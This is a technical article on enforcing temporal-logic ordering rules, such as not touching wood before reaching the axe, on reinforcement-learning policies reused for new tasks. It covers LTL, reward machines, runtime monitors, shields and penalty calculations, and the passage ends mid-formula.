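# Temporal-Logic Safety Constraints on Learned Policies Reused for New Tasks

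## Ordering rules, learned policies and what reuse changes

A temporal-logic safety constraint is a rule about the order or timing of events, such as "Do not touch the wood before you have the axe", written in a formal language so that a computer can check it. Researchers put such rules on agents that learn by trial and error, for example a robot that has to fetch parts in a fixed sequence. Learning this way is slow, so they want to train an agent once and reuse all or part of what it learned on new tasks. An agent that obeyed a rule in training may break it in a new task. Sometimes the rule applies only in the new task, so the agent never trained under it.

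### Reinforcement learning

The field calls this kind of trial and error reinforcement learning. Guo, Işik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, give the usual model. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The agent also receives a reward, which is just a number. A policy is the learned rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

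r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Discounting makes early reward worth more than late reward. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching an axe and nothing otherwise. A route of four moves is then worth 0.9³, about 0.73, and a route of six moves is worth 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Training therefore favours the four-move route unless something along it reduces the reward. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms optimise task performance and do not guarantee that the policy satisfies a safety constraint, during training or after deployment.

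### Linear temporal logic

Rules about events use propositions, which are true-or-false facts about the current state, such as "the agent is at the axe". A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. *Skill Transfer for Temporal Task Specification*, by Liu, Shah and colleagues, uses a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where the proposition "wood" becomes true when the agent enters a cell that holds wood. Walking over the wood and collecting it are therefore the same event.

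As the agent moves, the labelling function turns its run into a sequence of sets of propositions, called a trace. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a language for statements about traces. It has the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and adds operators for time:

- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step. X axe means that the agent is at the axe one step from now.
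- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step. F wood means that the agent gets to the wood sooner or later.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step. G ¬lava means that the agent never steps into lava.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that. ¬wood U axe means that the agent gets to the axe and touches no wood on the way.

"Until" does not require φ to hold at the step where ψ first holds. If ψ holds at the first step, the formula is true because there are no earlier steps at which φ must hold.

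A policy usually produces many traces, because the environment, the policy or both involve chance. The probability that a policy satisfies a formula is the probability that the formula is true for the trace of a run under that policy.

### Three kinds of order

"First a, then b" is ambiguous in English. Liu and colleagues distinguish three readings, which they take from earlier work on inferring task rules from demonstrations.

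A hard order, ¬b U a, forbids b before a. A soft order, F(a ∧ F b), allows an early b as long as b also happens at the same step as a or later. A strictly soft order, F(a ∧ X F b), also allows an early b but requires b to happen at a later step than a.

The hard form matters most for safety. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, use it as a template for tasks such as setting a dinner table. They draw the subtasks as a graph with arrows from earlier to later ones, then write a hard order between each subtask and every subtask downstream of it.

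The table shows the status of each formula after a few short beginnings of a run. "Open" means that the formula is not yet true but some continuation of the run would make it true.

| Beginning of the run | Hard: ¬b U a | Soft: F(a ∧ F b) | Strictly soft: F(a ∧ X F b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| a and b in the same step | satisfied | satisfied | open |
| a, no b so far | satisfied | open | open |
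| b, then a | broken for good | open | open |
| b, then a, then b | broken for good | satisfied | satisfied |
| neither so far | open | open | open |

As the third row shows, a hard order does not require b at all, so a designer who wants the wood as well as the order has to add F wood separately. The hard order also accepts a and b in the same step, which the strictly soft order does not, so it is not simply the strictest of the three.

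Only the hard column contains the entry "broken for good". Any beginning of a run can be extended with a step at which a holds and then another at which b holds. The extended run satisfies the strictly soft order and therefore the soft one too, so no past event can rule out either. The hard order is permanently violated if b holds at a step and a has not held at that step or earlier, because every continuation of the run still contains that step. In the automaton for the formula (a finite machine that tracks the run's progress), this event leads to a failure state that the automaton can never leave.

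That argument applies only to the formula. In a world with one log, an agent that burns the log before finding the axe can no longer satisfy the soft order, even though the formula itself still allows it. A fixed limit on episode length can have the same effect.

### Safety, liveness and the two halves of "until"

Computer scientists have long distinguished breaches that are final from goals that are only unmet so far. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave this distinction the form that people still use, treating a property as a set of infinite runs.

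A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run that satisfies it. Informally, a "bad thing" has happened at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied. One example is an ordering rule, first come, first served, where the bad thing is serving a request while an earlier one still waits. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. Termination is an example, since a program may yet finish however long it has run. By this definition, the soft and strictly soft orders are liveness properties.

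Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Until" is one of their illustrations, and for the hard order the split is easy to write down with one more operator. Weak until, φ W ψ, means that φ holds until ψ does, or that φ holds forever if ψ never comes. Then

¬b U a = (¬b W a) ∧ F a.

The hard order combines a safety property, "no b before a", with a liveness property, "a will happen". An agent that stands still forever satisfies the safety property but fails the liveness property.

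Engineers who write software requirements tend to want an ordering rule that doesn't require the first event to happen. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, writes "S precedes P" as ¬P W S, which does not require S ever to occur. The hard order in the reinforcement-learning papers does require S to occur, because there the rule is also part of a task that the agent has to finish.

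This difference determines which rules an outside mechanism can enforce. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied programs that watch another program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. His running example, which resembles the axe and the wood, is that the program may not send a message after it has read a file. He proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, based on what has happened so far, and that is never justified for a liveness property. The result is essentially the same if the mechanism replaces the forbidden step with a permitted one instead of halting the program.

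A mechanism that stops the agent at the edge of the wood can uphold ¬wood W axe, but it cannot get the agent the axe. Schneider notes the related danger that a mechanism enforcing a stricter rule than the intended one also enforces the intended one, and in the extreme case the stricter rule permits no runs at all. A low violation rate, the share of runs that break the safety part, is hard to interpret without the success rate, because an agent that never moves has a violation rate of zero.

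### The axe and the wood

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the trouble with reuse on a five-by-five grid map with wood and an axe. The agent has learned separate policies for F axe and F wood. It then receives a task it was not trained on.

Suppose first that the task is F(axe ∧ F wood), a soft order. The agent can run the axe policy until it reaches the axe, then switch to the wood policy. This works wherever the objects are, as long as each policy reaches its goal from where it starts.

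Now suppose the task is F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), which requires the agent to fetch the wood but not touch any wood before it has the axe. The agent's path to the axe runs through cells that contain wood. If it runs the same two policies in the same order, it touches wood, then the axe, then wood again. This is the fifth row of the table, where the soft order is satisfied but the hard order is permanently violated.

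Neither policy has malfunctioned. The axe policy takes the agent to the axe by a short route, as it was trained to do. Training did not penalize crossing wood, so the policy did not learn to avoid it, and the phrase "reaches the axe" does not specify which cells the agent crosses. The map has a safe route around the wood, but neither policy follows it. With only these two policies, the agent can either break the rule or not set out. LTL-Transfer, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, compares the policies with the new formula before the agent moves, and in this case the agent does not start.

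If the training tasks had included ¬wood U axe, the agent might well have learned a policy that reaches the axe while avoiding wood, which would have made the new task easy. A policy's behavior on the way to its goal depends on the formulas used to train it, which a label such as "axe skill" does not specify.

### Forms of reuse

The simplest form of reuse is to run one policy after another, as in the example. Researchers train a policy for each subtask, or one policy that takes the current subgoal as input, and a planner picks the sequence. The policies are often skills (also called options), which have conditions for starting and stopping. Safety aside, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) describes such methods as potentially myopic, since an agent that attends to one subgoal at a time may choose a poor route to the overall goal.

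Other methods merge what the agent has learned into something new. A value function estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. If an agent has one such function for the axe and another for the wood, it can in principle combine the two numbers for each action and prefer moves that are good for reaching the axe and bad for reaching the wood. One must then prove that the merged numbers rank actions correctly. Kuo, Katz and Barbu merge neural networks instead. They use a small network for each proposition and each operator, and assemble these into a larger network that has the same structure as the formula.

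A third group of methods trains a single policy that is given the formula. In LTL2Action, by Vaezipoor and colleagues, a neural network takes the formula's syntax tree as input, and after every step the system reduces the formula to what remains to be satisfied. For example, once the agent has reached the axe, ¬wood U axe drops out and F wood is left. Unlike a chain of separately trained skills, the policy receives the ordering rule from the first step. But it has to learn what "until" means from its training formulas, and it may learn this imperfectly. Guo and colleagues compare five methods built for unseen formulas. Some give the policy a representation of the whole remaining task, while others give it only the next subgoal or a sequence of subgoals. They write that how well such methods generalise across unseen formulas and varied environments is insufficiently understood.

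These forms can all be zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training on the new task. In fine-tuning, the agent starts from its old policy and continues to learn under the new formula. It may well learn the way around the wood, but it may touch the wood many times while learning. This does little harm in a simulator. Where a violation does real and lasting damage, learning by violating the constraint defeats its purpose, unless something else blocks the action during training.

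### Four meanings of "the constraint holds"

Papers on these methods often state that an agent "satisfies" or "respects" a constraint, but the meaning varies between papers. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven mathematical formulations. For ordering rules, most uses have one of three broad meanings, and experiments add a fourth.

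In the strongest sense, satisfying the constraint means that every run obeys it. This is usually formalized as the constraint holding "almost surely", meaning that the probability of a breach is zero. If episodes have limited length and the environment has finitely many states and actions, this means that no run that can occur breaks the rule.

A weaker guarantee allows a small probability of violation. Mestres and colleagues require the agent to stay inside a safe set of states at every step of the episode with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred breaks the rule on average. This limit applies to the whole episode. Allowing a one per cent risk at each step would be a much weaker guarantee, because the risks accumulate.

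The most common constraint in safe reinforcement learning limits an average. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and requires the expected total cost to stay below a threshold. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this approach to the expected cost having the same mathematical form as the expected reward, which lets the same algorithms handle both. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to temporal logic. An automaton detects violations of the formula, each violation becomes a penalty, and the training algorithm weighs the penalties against the reward. In experiments in two simulated environments, including the driving simulator CARLA, the method consistently reduced violations, which is a weaker result than eliminating them.

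A policy can meet a limit on average damage and still exceed that limit in many individual runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only expected damage is limited to 5, the optimal policy goes left each time with probability 5/6. Its average damage is exactly 5, but one run in six ends with no damage and about one in three ends with more than 5.

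Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so capping that number at 0.05 also caps the probability at 0.05. A cap on the probability does not limit the expected number in the same way. If an agent enters an unsafe area in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for a hundred steps, the probability of a breach is only 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1. Under a hard ordering rule, the first early touch of the wood is a breach that cannot be undone, so the designer can assign a cost of 1 at that moment and none afterwards. The expected total cost then equals the probability of a breach, provided costs are not discounted. With γ at 0.99, a breach after a hundred steps adds only 0.37 to the total.

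The fourth meaning is that few or no violations were observed. Liu and colleagues report a violation rate of zero for LTL-Transfer on sets of 100 unseen tasks. They also argue why the rate should be zero. The count alone supports a much weaker claim, because zero violations in 100 independent runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble the test runs, which reuse makes less likely. A breach probability is specific to a policy, an environment and a distribution of starting states. In a chain of skills, the second skill starts wherever the first one stopped, which may be a state where its own training episodes rarely or never began. Even accurate breach probabilities for the individual skills may therefore not apply to the chain.

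## Compiling a formula into a reward machine, a monitor and a shield

A reward machine helps train an agent to follow an ordering rule, a monitor counts the agent's breaches, and a shield blocks them. All three start from a finite automaton that tracks how far each run has got with the formula, but they differ in what else they need. The example throughout is the axe-and-wood task, F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), in which the agent must fetch wood without touching any before it reaches the axe.

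### Progression

Progression rewrites a formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, took the rules from earlier work by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza and used them to train one agent on several tasks. Let σ be the set of propositions that are true at the current step, and write prog(φ) for the rewritten form of φ:

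- prog(p) is "true" if p is in σ and "false" if it is not.
- prog(¬φ) = ¬prog(φ), and prog(φ ∧ ψ) = prog(φ) ∧ prog(ψ). "Or" works the same way.
- prog(X φ) = φ.
- prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Under the rule for "until" (φ U ψ), either ψ holds now and the obligation ends, or φ holds now and the same obligation carries over to the next step. Since F ψ is short for "true U ψ", the rule turns F ψ into prog(ψ) ∨ F ψ.

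The rewriting is sound because a run satisfies φ from step i onwards exactly when it satisfies prog(φ) from step i + 1 onwards. A program can therefore discard the past and keep only the current formula. For the axe-and-wood task, there are four cases at the first step:

| True at this step | F wood becomes | ¬wood U axe becomes | The whole formula becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | F wood | ¬wood U axe | F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe) |
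| axe only | F wood | true | F wood |
| wood only | true | false | false |
| both | true | true | true |

If the agent touches wood first, it satisfies F wood. But the ordering rule becomes false ∨ (false ∧ (¬wood U axe)), which simplifies to false, so the whole formula is false. It stays false whatever the agent does next, because false always progresses to false.

These rules do not detect every contradiction. No run can satisfy F wood ∧ G ¬wood, but progression returns the same formula after every step as long as the agent stays away from wood. Detecting the contradiction requires a separate check of whether any run could still satisfy the remaining formula.

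### The automaton

Progressing F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe) produces only four formulas: the original, F wood, "true" and "false". These become the automaton's states, named "start", "axe seen", "accepted" and "failed" respectively. The last column of the table gives the rewards that turn the automaton into a reward machine.

| From | Condition | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | ¬wood ∧ ¬axe | start | 0 |
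| start | ¬wood ∧ axe | axe seen | 0 |
| start | wood ∧ axe | accepted | 1 |
| start | wood ∧ ¬axe | failed | 0 |
| axe seen | ¬wood | axe seen | 0 |
| axe seen | wood | accepted | 1 |
| accepted | anything | accepted | 0 |
| failed | anything | failed | 0 |

The conditions on the edges out of a state cover every case and never overlap, so there is always exactly one next state, which makes the automaton deterministic. Once the automaton reaches "axe seen", the agent may touch wood freely, and the proposition "axe" no longer appears on any edge.

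*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho et al., 2019) reports that translating a formula into an automaton is double-exponential in the worst case, so a formula of length n may need an automaton with on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states. It adds that existing translation tools work well in practice.

### The reward machine

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine by a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of terminal states and two functions. The first function gives the next state from the current state and σ. In the general definition, the second returns a reward function over environment states and actions, but a single number on each edge is enough for the axe and the wood.

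The machine gives a reward of 1 on the two edges into "accepted" and 0 everywhere else. "Accepted" and "failed" are terminal, so the episode ends there. Touching the wood too early carries no separate penalty, but the agent loses the chance to earn the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same scheme in an example where an agent must carry coffee to an office. Stepping on a decoration on the way ends the episode with no reward.

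Camacho and colleagues automated the translation of formulas into reward machines. They first translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which only accepts or rejects, and then add the rewards. They prove that the resulting machine gives every history exactly the reward that the specification assigns to it. If a specification attaches separate rewards to several formulas, the machine runs their automata in parallel, and its number of states is at most the product of theirs. The machine gives a reward whenever the history so far satisfies the formula, so an agent that continued after finishing the task could collect the reward again. Camacho and colleagues prevent this in their version of the office task by adding a clause to the formula. Ending the episode when the machine reaches "accepted" has the same effect.

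#### The product

With the machine attached, the reward for a step depends on the past. The same move onto the wood earns 1 if the agent has been to the axe and 0 otherwise. But standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

The product restores that assumption. Its states are pairs (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's. When the agent moves, the labelling function outputs σ, and the machine moves from u to its next state. A five-by-five map and a four-state machine give at most 100 pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy earns the same expected discounted reward in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached, so standard algorithms can train on the product directly.

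A policy that sees only s cannot, in general, satisfy a constraint on the order of events. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with wood on the left, the agent in the middle and an axe on the right, and the agent must reach the axe and then the wood. It has to move right from the middle cell the first time and left the second time. A policy that assigns one action to each cell moves the same way both times, so the agent either goes straight to the wood or shuttles between the middle and the axe forever.

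Randomness helps only a little. If the agent goes right from the middle cell with probability 0.99 every time, one run in a hundred breaks the rule, and the others take about 200 moves on average. A policy that also takes u as input can go right in "start" and left in "axe seen". This problem does not arise if the environment state already records the relevant history, such as in an inventory that lists the axe.

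#### Learning from the machine's structure

QRM, an algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues designed for reward machines, learns separate action values for each machine state, which gives the agent a separate policy for each stage of the task. A single step in the environment can update all of them. If the agent moves onto the wood, the algorithm can work out that the move would have failed in "start" and earned 1 in "axe seen", whichever state the machine was actually in.

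Reward that comes only at the end still makes learning slow. Camacho and colleagues add intermediate rewards, using a method known as reward shaping that provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They treat the machine by itself as a small decision problem and compute a value v(u) for each of its states. An edge from u to u′ with reward r then pays

r + v(u) − γv(u′).

With γ = 0.9 and a map on which no cell holds both objects, v is 0.9 for "start", 1 for "axe seen" and 0 for the two terminal states. The agent gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for reaching the axe and 0.9 for touching the wood too early. But an agent that goes to the axe first can then get 1 + 1 = 2 at the wood. If that takes one more step, its discounted total is 1.8, twice the reward for the early touch. Camacho and colleagues point out the same effect in the office task, where shaping rewards the agent for stepping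 on a decoration. The sign of the reward on a single edge therefore doesn't show whether the designer wants the event to happen.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a cell. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) avoid compiling whole formulas because the resulting automata tend to be large and hard to interpret. They use a reward machine for the stages of the task, and formulas about measured signals for the events that trigger its transitions. In one of their tasks, the agent has to pick up a key and then open a door. As in the ordinary product, the policy receives the machine's state along with its observation of the environment.

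### Formulas over infinite runs

Every run that satisfies the axe-and-wood formula does so after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it. Formulas with this property are called co-safe. A patrol task such as GF axe ∧ GF wood, which requires the agent to keep returning to both places forever, is not co-safe. No finite run completes the patrol or rules it out, so the automaton has no "accepted" state to reach.

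Such formulas need a Büchi automaton, which accepts any infinite run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for GF wood. The automaton moves to the accepting state at every step with wood and to the other state otherwise.

Some Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent. For example, the formula FG b requires that b always holds from some point on, and a Büchi automaton for it has to guess when that point has come. In a random environment, a guess that is right for one future may be wrong for another. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) uses automata with two deterministic parts and jumps from one part to the other that read no input. The agent can take these jumps as extra actions. For FG b, the agent jumps when it is ready to maintain b, and any later step without b leads to a state from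 which the automaton can never accept. The agent trains on the product of this automaton and the environment, and receives rewards for reaching accepting states.

### The monitor

A monitor reads a run and reports its status. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, stress that monitoring only detects violations and does not influence the system. Monitoring also needs no model of the system, because it considers only the run that actually takes place.

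After each step the monitor gives one of three verdicts on the run so far:

- "Satisfied" means that every continuation satisfies the formula.
- "Violated" means that no continuation satisfies it.
- "Undecided" means that some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

For the axe-and-wood task, the monitor is the automaton with a verdict attached to each state: "satisfied" for "accepted", "violated" for "failed", and "undecided" for the other two. The table shows two runs.

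| Step | Run 1 | State | Verdict | Run 2 | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | start | undecided | neither | start | undecided |
| 2 | axe | axe seen | undecided | wood | failed | violated |
| 3 | neither | axe seen | undecided | axe | failed | violated |
| 4 | wood | accepted | satisfied | wood | failed | violated |

Run 2 results from chaining separately learned axe and wood policies on a map where the wood lies in the way. The monitor reports the violation at step 2, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes the verdict.

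Bauer and colleagues prove that their monitors give a final verdict at the earliest possible step. They build one Büchi automaton for the formula and another for its negation, and in each they find the states from which some accepting run exists. If the steps observed so far lead to none of these states in the formula's automaton, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the verdict is "violated". If the same happens in the automaton for the negation, the verdict is "satisfied". This check also detects the contradiction in F wood ∧ G ¬wood before the agent has moved. Their worked example, ¬spawn U init, forbids a C++ program to start a thread before initialisation has finished. It has the same form as the rule about the axe.

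#### What a monitor can never settle

For some formulas, only one final verdict is possible. The monitor for F wood can report "satisfied" but never "violated", and the monitor for G ¬lava can report "violated" but never "satisfied". The monitor for ¬wood U axe can report either, but it never reports "violated" for an agent that stands still forever, even though that agent violates the formula, because at every moment the agent could still go to the axe.

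For other formulas, a monitor can never reach a final verdict. GF wood always stays undecided, because any finite run can continue with infinitely many visits to the wood or with none. Bauer and colleagues call a beginning "ugly" if no further observation can lead to a final verdict, and a formula monitorable if it has no ugly beginnings. A verdict can also become impossible partway through a run. For X wood ∨ GF wood, the monitor reports "satisfied" if the agent is at the wood at the second step. If it is not, only GF wood remains, and the monitor can be switched off.

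In a later version of the paper, Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a survey of real software specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state with the verdict "undecided". The other 54 were monitorable, and their monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols. None of the monitors reached the double-exponential worst-case size.

A monitor evaluates the formula without information about the terrain, so if the agent is sliding towards the wood and cannot stop, the verdict remains "undecided" until contact.

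### The shield

A program that prevents breaches has to act before they happen, so it needs a model of where each action can lead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example that a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. They compute a shield from an automaton for the safety rule and a finite model of the environment. The model may be coarse, but it has to include every relevant behavior of the real environment.

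The shield enforces only the safety part of the task, ¬wood W axe, and leaves F wood to the agent. The automaton for this part has three states: "waiting" before the agent reaches the axe, "free" afterwards, and "failed". Combining the automaton with the model gives a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses any outcome the model allows. The agent wins if it never enters a failed state.

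The algorithm for solving the game starts with all combined states except the failed ones. It removes every state in which every available action could lead outside the current set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can avoid failure whatever the environment does.

#### A worked grid

The agent starts in A1 on this grid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
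|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | ice | ice | wood |
| B | empty | empty | empty | axe |

It can move north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. On ice, any move may send it one cell east instead of in the chosen direction.

Setting aside the failed states leaves six cells where the agent can be waiting (A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3) and all eight cells where it can be free. The computation then runs as follows:

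1. In A3, while waiting, every move may end on the wood in A4. Remove A3.
2. In A2, while waiting, every move may end in A3. Remove A2.
3. In each of the other waiting cells, at least one move stays within the set. In the free states no move can break the rule. Nothing more changes.

The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the agent in the winning region. While the agent is waiting, the shield blocks three moves: east from A1, north from B2 and north from B3. The agent can still go south, travel along the bottom row to the axe and then step north onto the wood. Once the agent has the axe, the shield blocks nothing.

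An agent standing in A2 has not broken the rule and might get off the ice safely, so a monitor would report "undecided". The shield keeps the agent out of A2 because the model allows two slips in a row.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve can close. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states.

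#### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's decision. A preemptive shield, placed before the decision, gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which in A1 are north, south and west. The learning algorithm must be able to choose from a list that changes from step to step.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. This works even with a finished policy that was trained without a shield, which makes it the natural form for reuse. But a bad replacement can stop the agent from finishing its task. If the policy always picks east in A1 and the shield always substitutes north, the agent breaks no rule but bumps into the wall forever and never reaches the axe. Alshiekh and colleagues give the agent more influence by letting it submit a ranking of actions, and the shield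 takes the first safe one.

If learning continues behind a post-posed shield, the designer also has to decide what the agent should learn from a correction. The designer can penalise the proposed action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training.

In one shielding experiment, a robot on a nine-by-nine grid had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The order was part of the rewarded task, and the shield enforced only the two prohibitions. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only the agents without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster.

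### A current implementation

Building a shield has long required custom code and expertise in formal methods. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents two tools that remove much of this work. TempestPy is a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard training software. MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery floors and moving opponents, and generates the model needed for shielding directly from the grid's definition.

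These shields can work with probabilities as well as worst cases. For each state s and action a, TempestPy computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′ that any policy can achieve. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky ones.

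Suppose the agent on the grid above slips east on ice with probability 0.1. In A3 its safest move is south, with a risk of 0.1. In A2 it is harmed only if it slips twice, so the lowest risk there is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With δ = 0.01 the shield lets the waiting agent step from A1 or B2 onto the ice in A2, but not from B3 into A3. With δ = 0.001 it blocks all three moves, as the worst-case shield does.

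The threshold δ limits the risk of each decision, calculated as if the agent takes the safest course afterwards. It does not limit the risk of the whole episode, so an agent that keeps stepping from A1 onto the ice and back can run a total risk far above δ.

Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded training in two environments, averaging five runs in each case. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal near lava on tiles where it slipped with probability 0.1. It earned 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. The agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 reached high rewards early and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent also eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

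In the second environment, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield used a threshold of zero, assuming the opponent's worst possible behaviour. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent well, so its reward stayed low and the opponent kept capturing it.

These conditions favour a shield, because the model matches the environment by construction. Outside MiniGridSafe, users have to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into its states. TempestPy also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces. Both test rules concern places or events to avoid, regardless of order. An ordering rule would fit the same format if users added an "axe seen" variable to the model and marked as unsafe any state in which the agent touches wood before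 that variable is true.

### Teaching, reporting and preventing

| | Part of the formula it uses | When it needs labels | Model of the dynamics | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | the whole formula | in training, and afterwards if the policy takes the machine state as input | none | teaches |
| Monitor | the whole formula, though some formulas stay undecided | during every run it checks | none | reports |
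| Shield | the safety part | during every run it controls | a finite model that covers what the environment can do | prevents |

The differences matter most when the task changes. A new formula gives a new monitor immediately, and the monitor works with any policy. A new shield requires solving the game again, but the model can stay the same if the environment has not changed. A new reward machine has no effect on an existing policy until the agent trains with it, so the agent cannot learn the new rule from it in zero-shot reuse.

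All three depend on the labelling function. If the detector misses a patch of wood, the reward machine rewards the agent as if it had obeyed, the monitor reports no violation and the shield lets the agent walk into the wood.

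## What theory says about learning a constraint from reward

A reward machine turns an ordering rule into rewards, and training then searches for the policy with the highest total reward. The trained policy will obey the rule in later use only if three conditions hold, each of which can fail on its own: the highest-reward policy obeys the rule, training finds that policy or comes close to it, and the agent faces the same decision problem in use as in training.

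### When the best policy breaks the rule

Take the rule ¬wood U axe, with a reward of 1 for reaching the axe, no penalty for a breach, and a discount factor of 0.95. The agent has two routes. The short one ends at step 6, counting the first step as step 0, but on the last move the agent slips onto the wood instead of the axe with probability 0.1. The detour ends at step 20 and carries no risk. The expected values are:

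- short path: 0.9 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.662
- detour: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358

The short path is optimal, so an algorithm that solves this problem perfectly produces an agent that breaks the rule in one run out of ten. The agent loses its reward when it breaks the rule, but discounting lowers the expected return of the detour by more than this risk lowers that of the short path. Reward shaping does not help, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

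The designer can add a penalty P for touching the wood too early. The agent then prefers the detour if

0.95⁶ × (0.9 − 0.1P) < 0.95²⁰,

which requires P to be above about 4.1. If the only safe route ends at step 60, P has to exceed about 8.4. A designer who settles on a penalty of 5 gets an obedient agent on the first map. The same penalty on the second map produces an agent that takes the short path and breaks the rule.

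| Chance of a breach on the short path | Penalty needed if the detour ends at step 20 | Penalty needed if the detour ends at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 50 | 93 |
| 0.01% | 5,100 | 9,400 |

Rare breaches need larger penalties, because training weights each penalty by its probability. The designer could instead raise the discount factor. At 0.993, the agent takes the 20-step detour even with no penalty for a breach, but it takes the 60-step detour only if the factor is above 0.998.

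Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that choosing better reward values or a better discount factor cannot remove the problem in general. Their environment offers a similar choice, between a fast action that may fail and a slow one that reaches the goal with probability 1. The designer has to fix the reward machine and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities. Whatever the designer picks, the fast action earns more reward under some transition probabilities. The result holds for reaching goals and for avoiding states, even if rewards can depend on the whole history. Some translations from LTL to discounted reward preserve the optimal policies once the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close it has to be depends on the unknown probabilities.

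### Penalties that provably suffice

If the designer knows enough about the environment, a safe penalty can be calculated. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a formula for it. Suppose that the decision problem has n states, that rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and that every action has a single certain outcome. The designer replaces the reward in every unsafe state with

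−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

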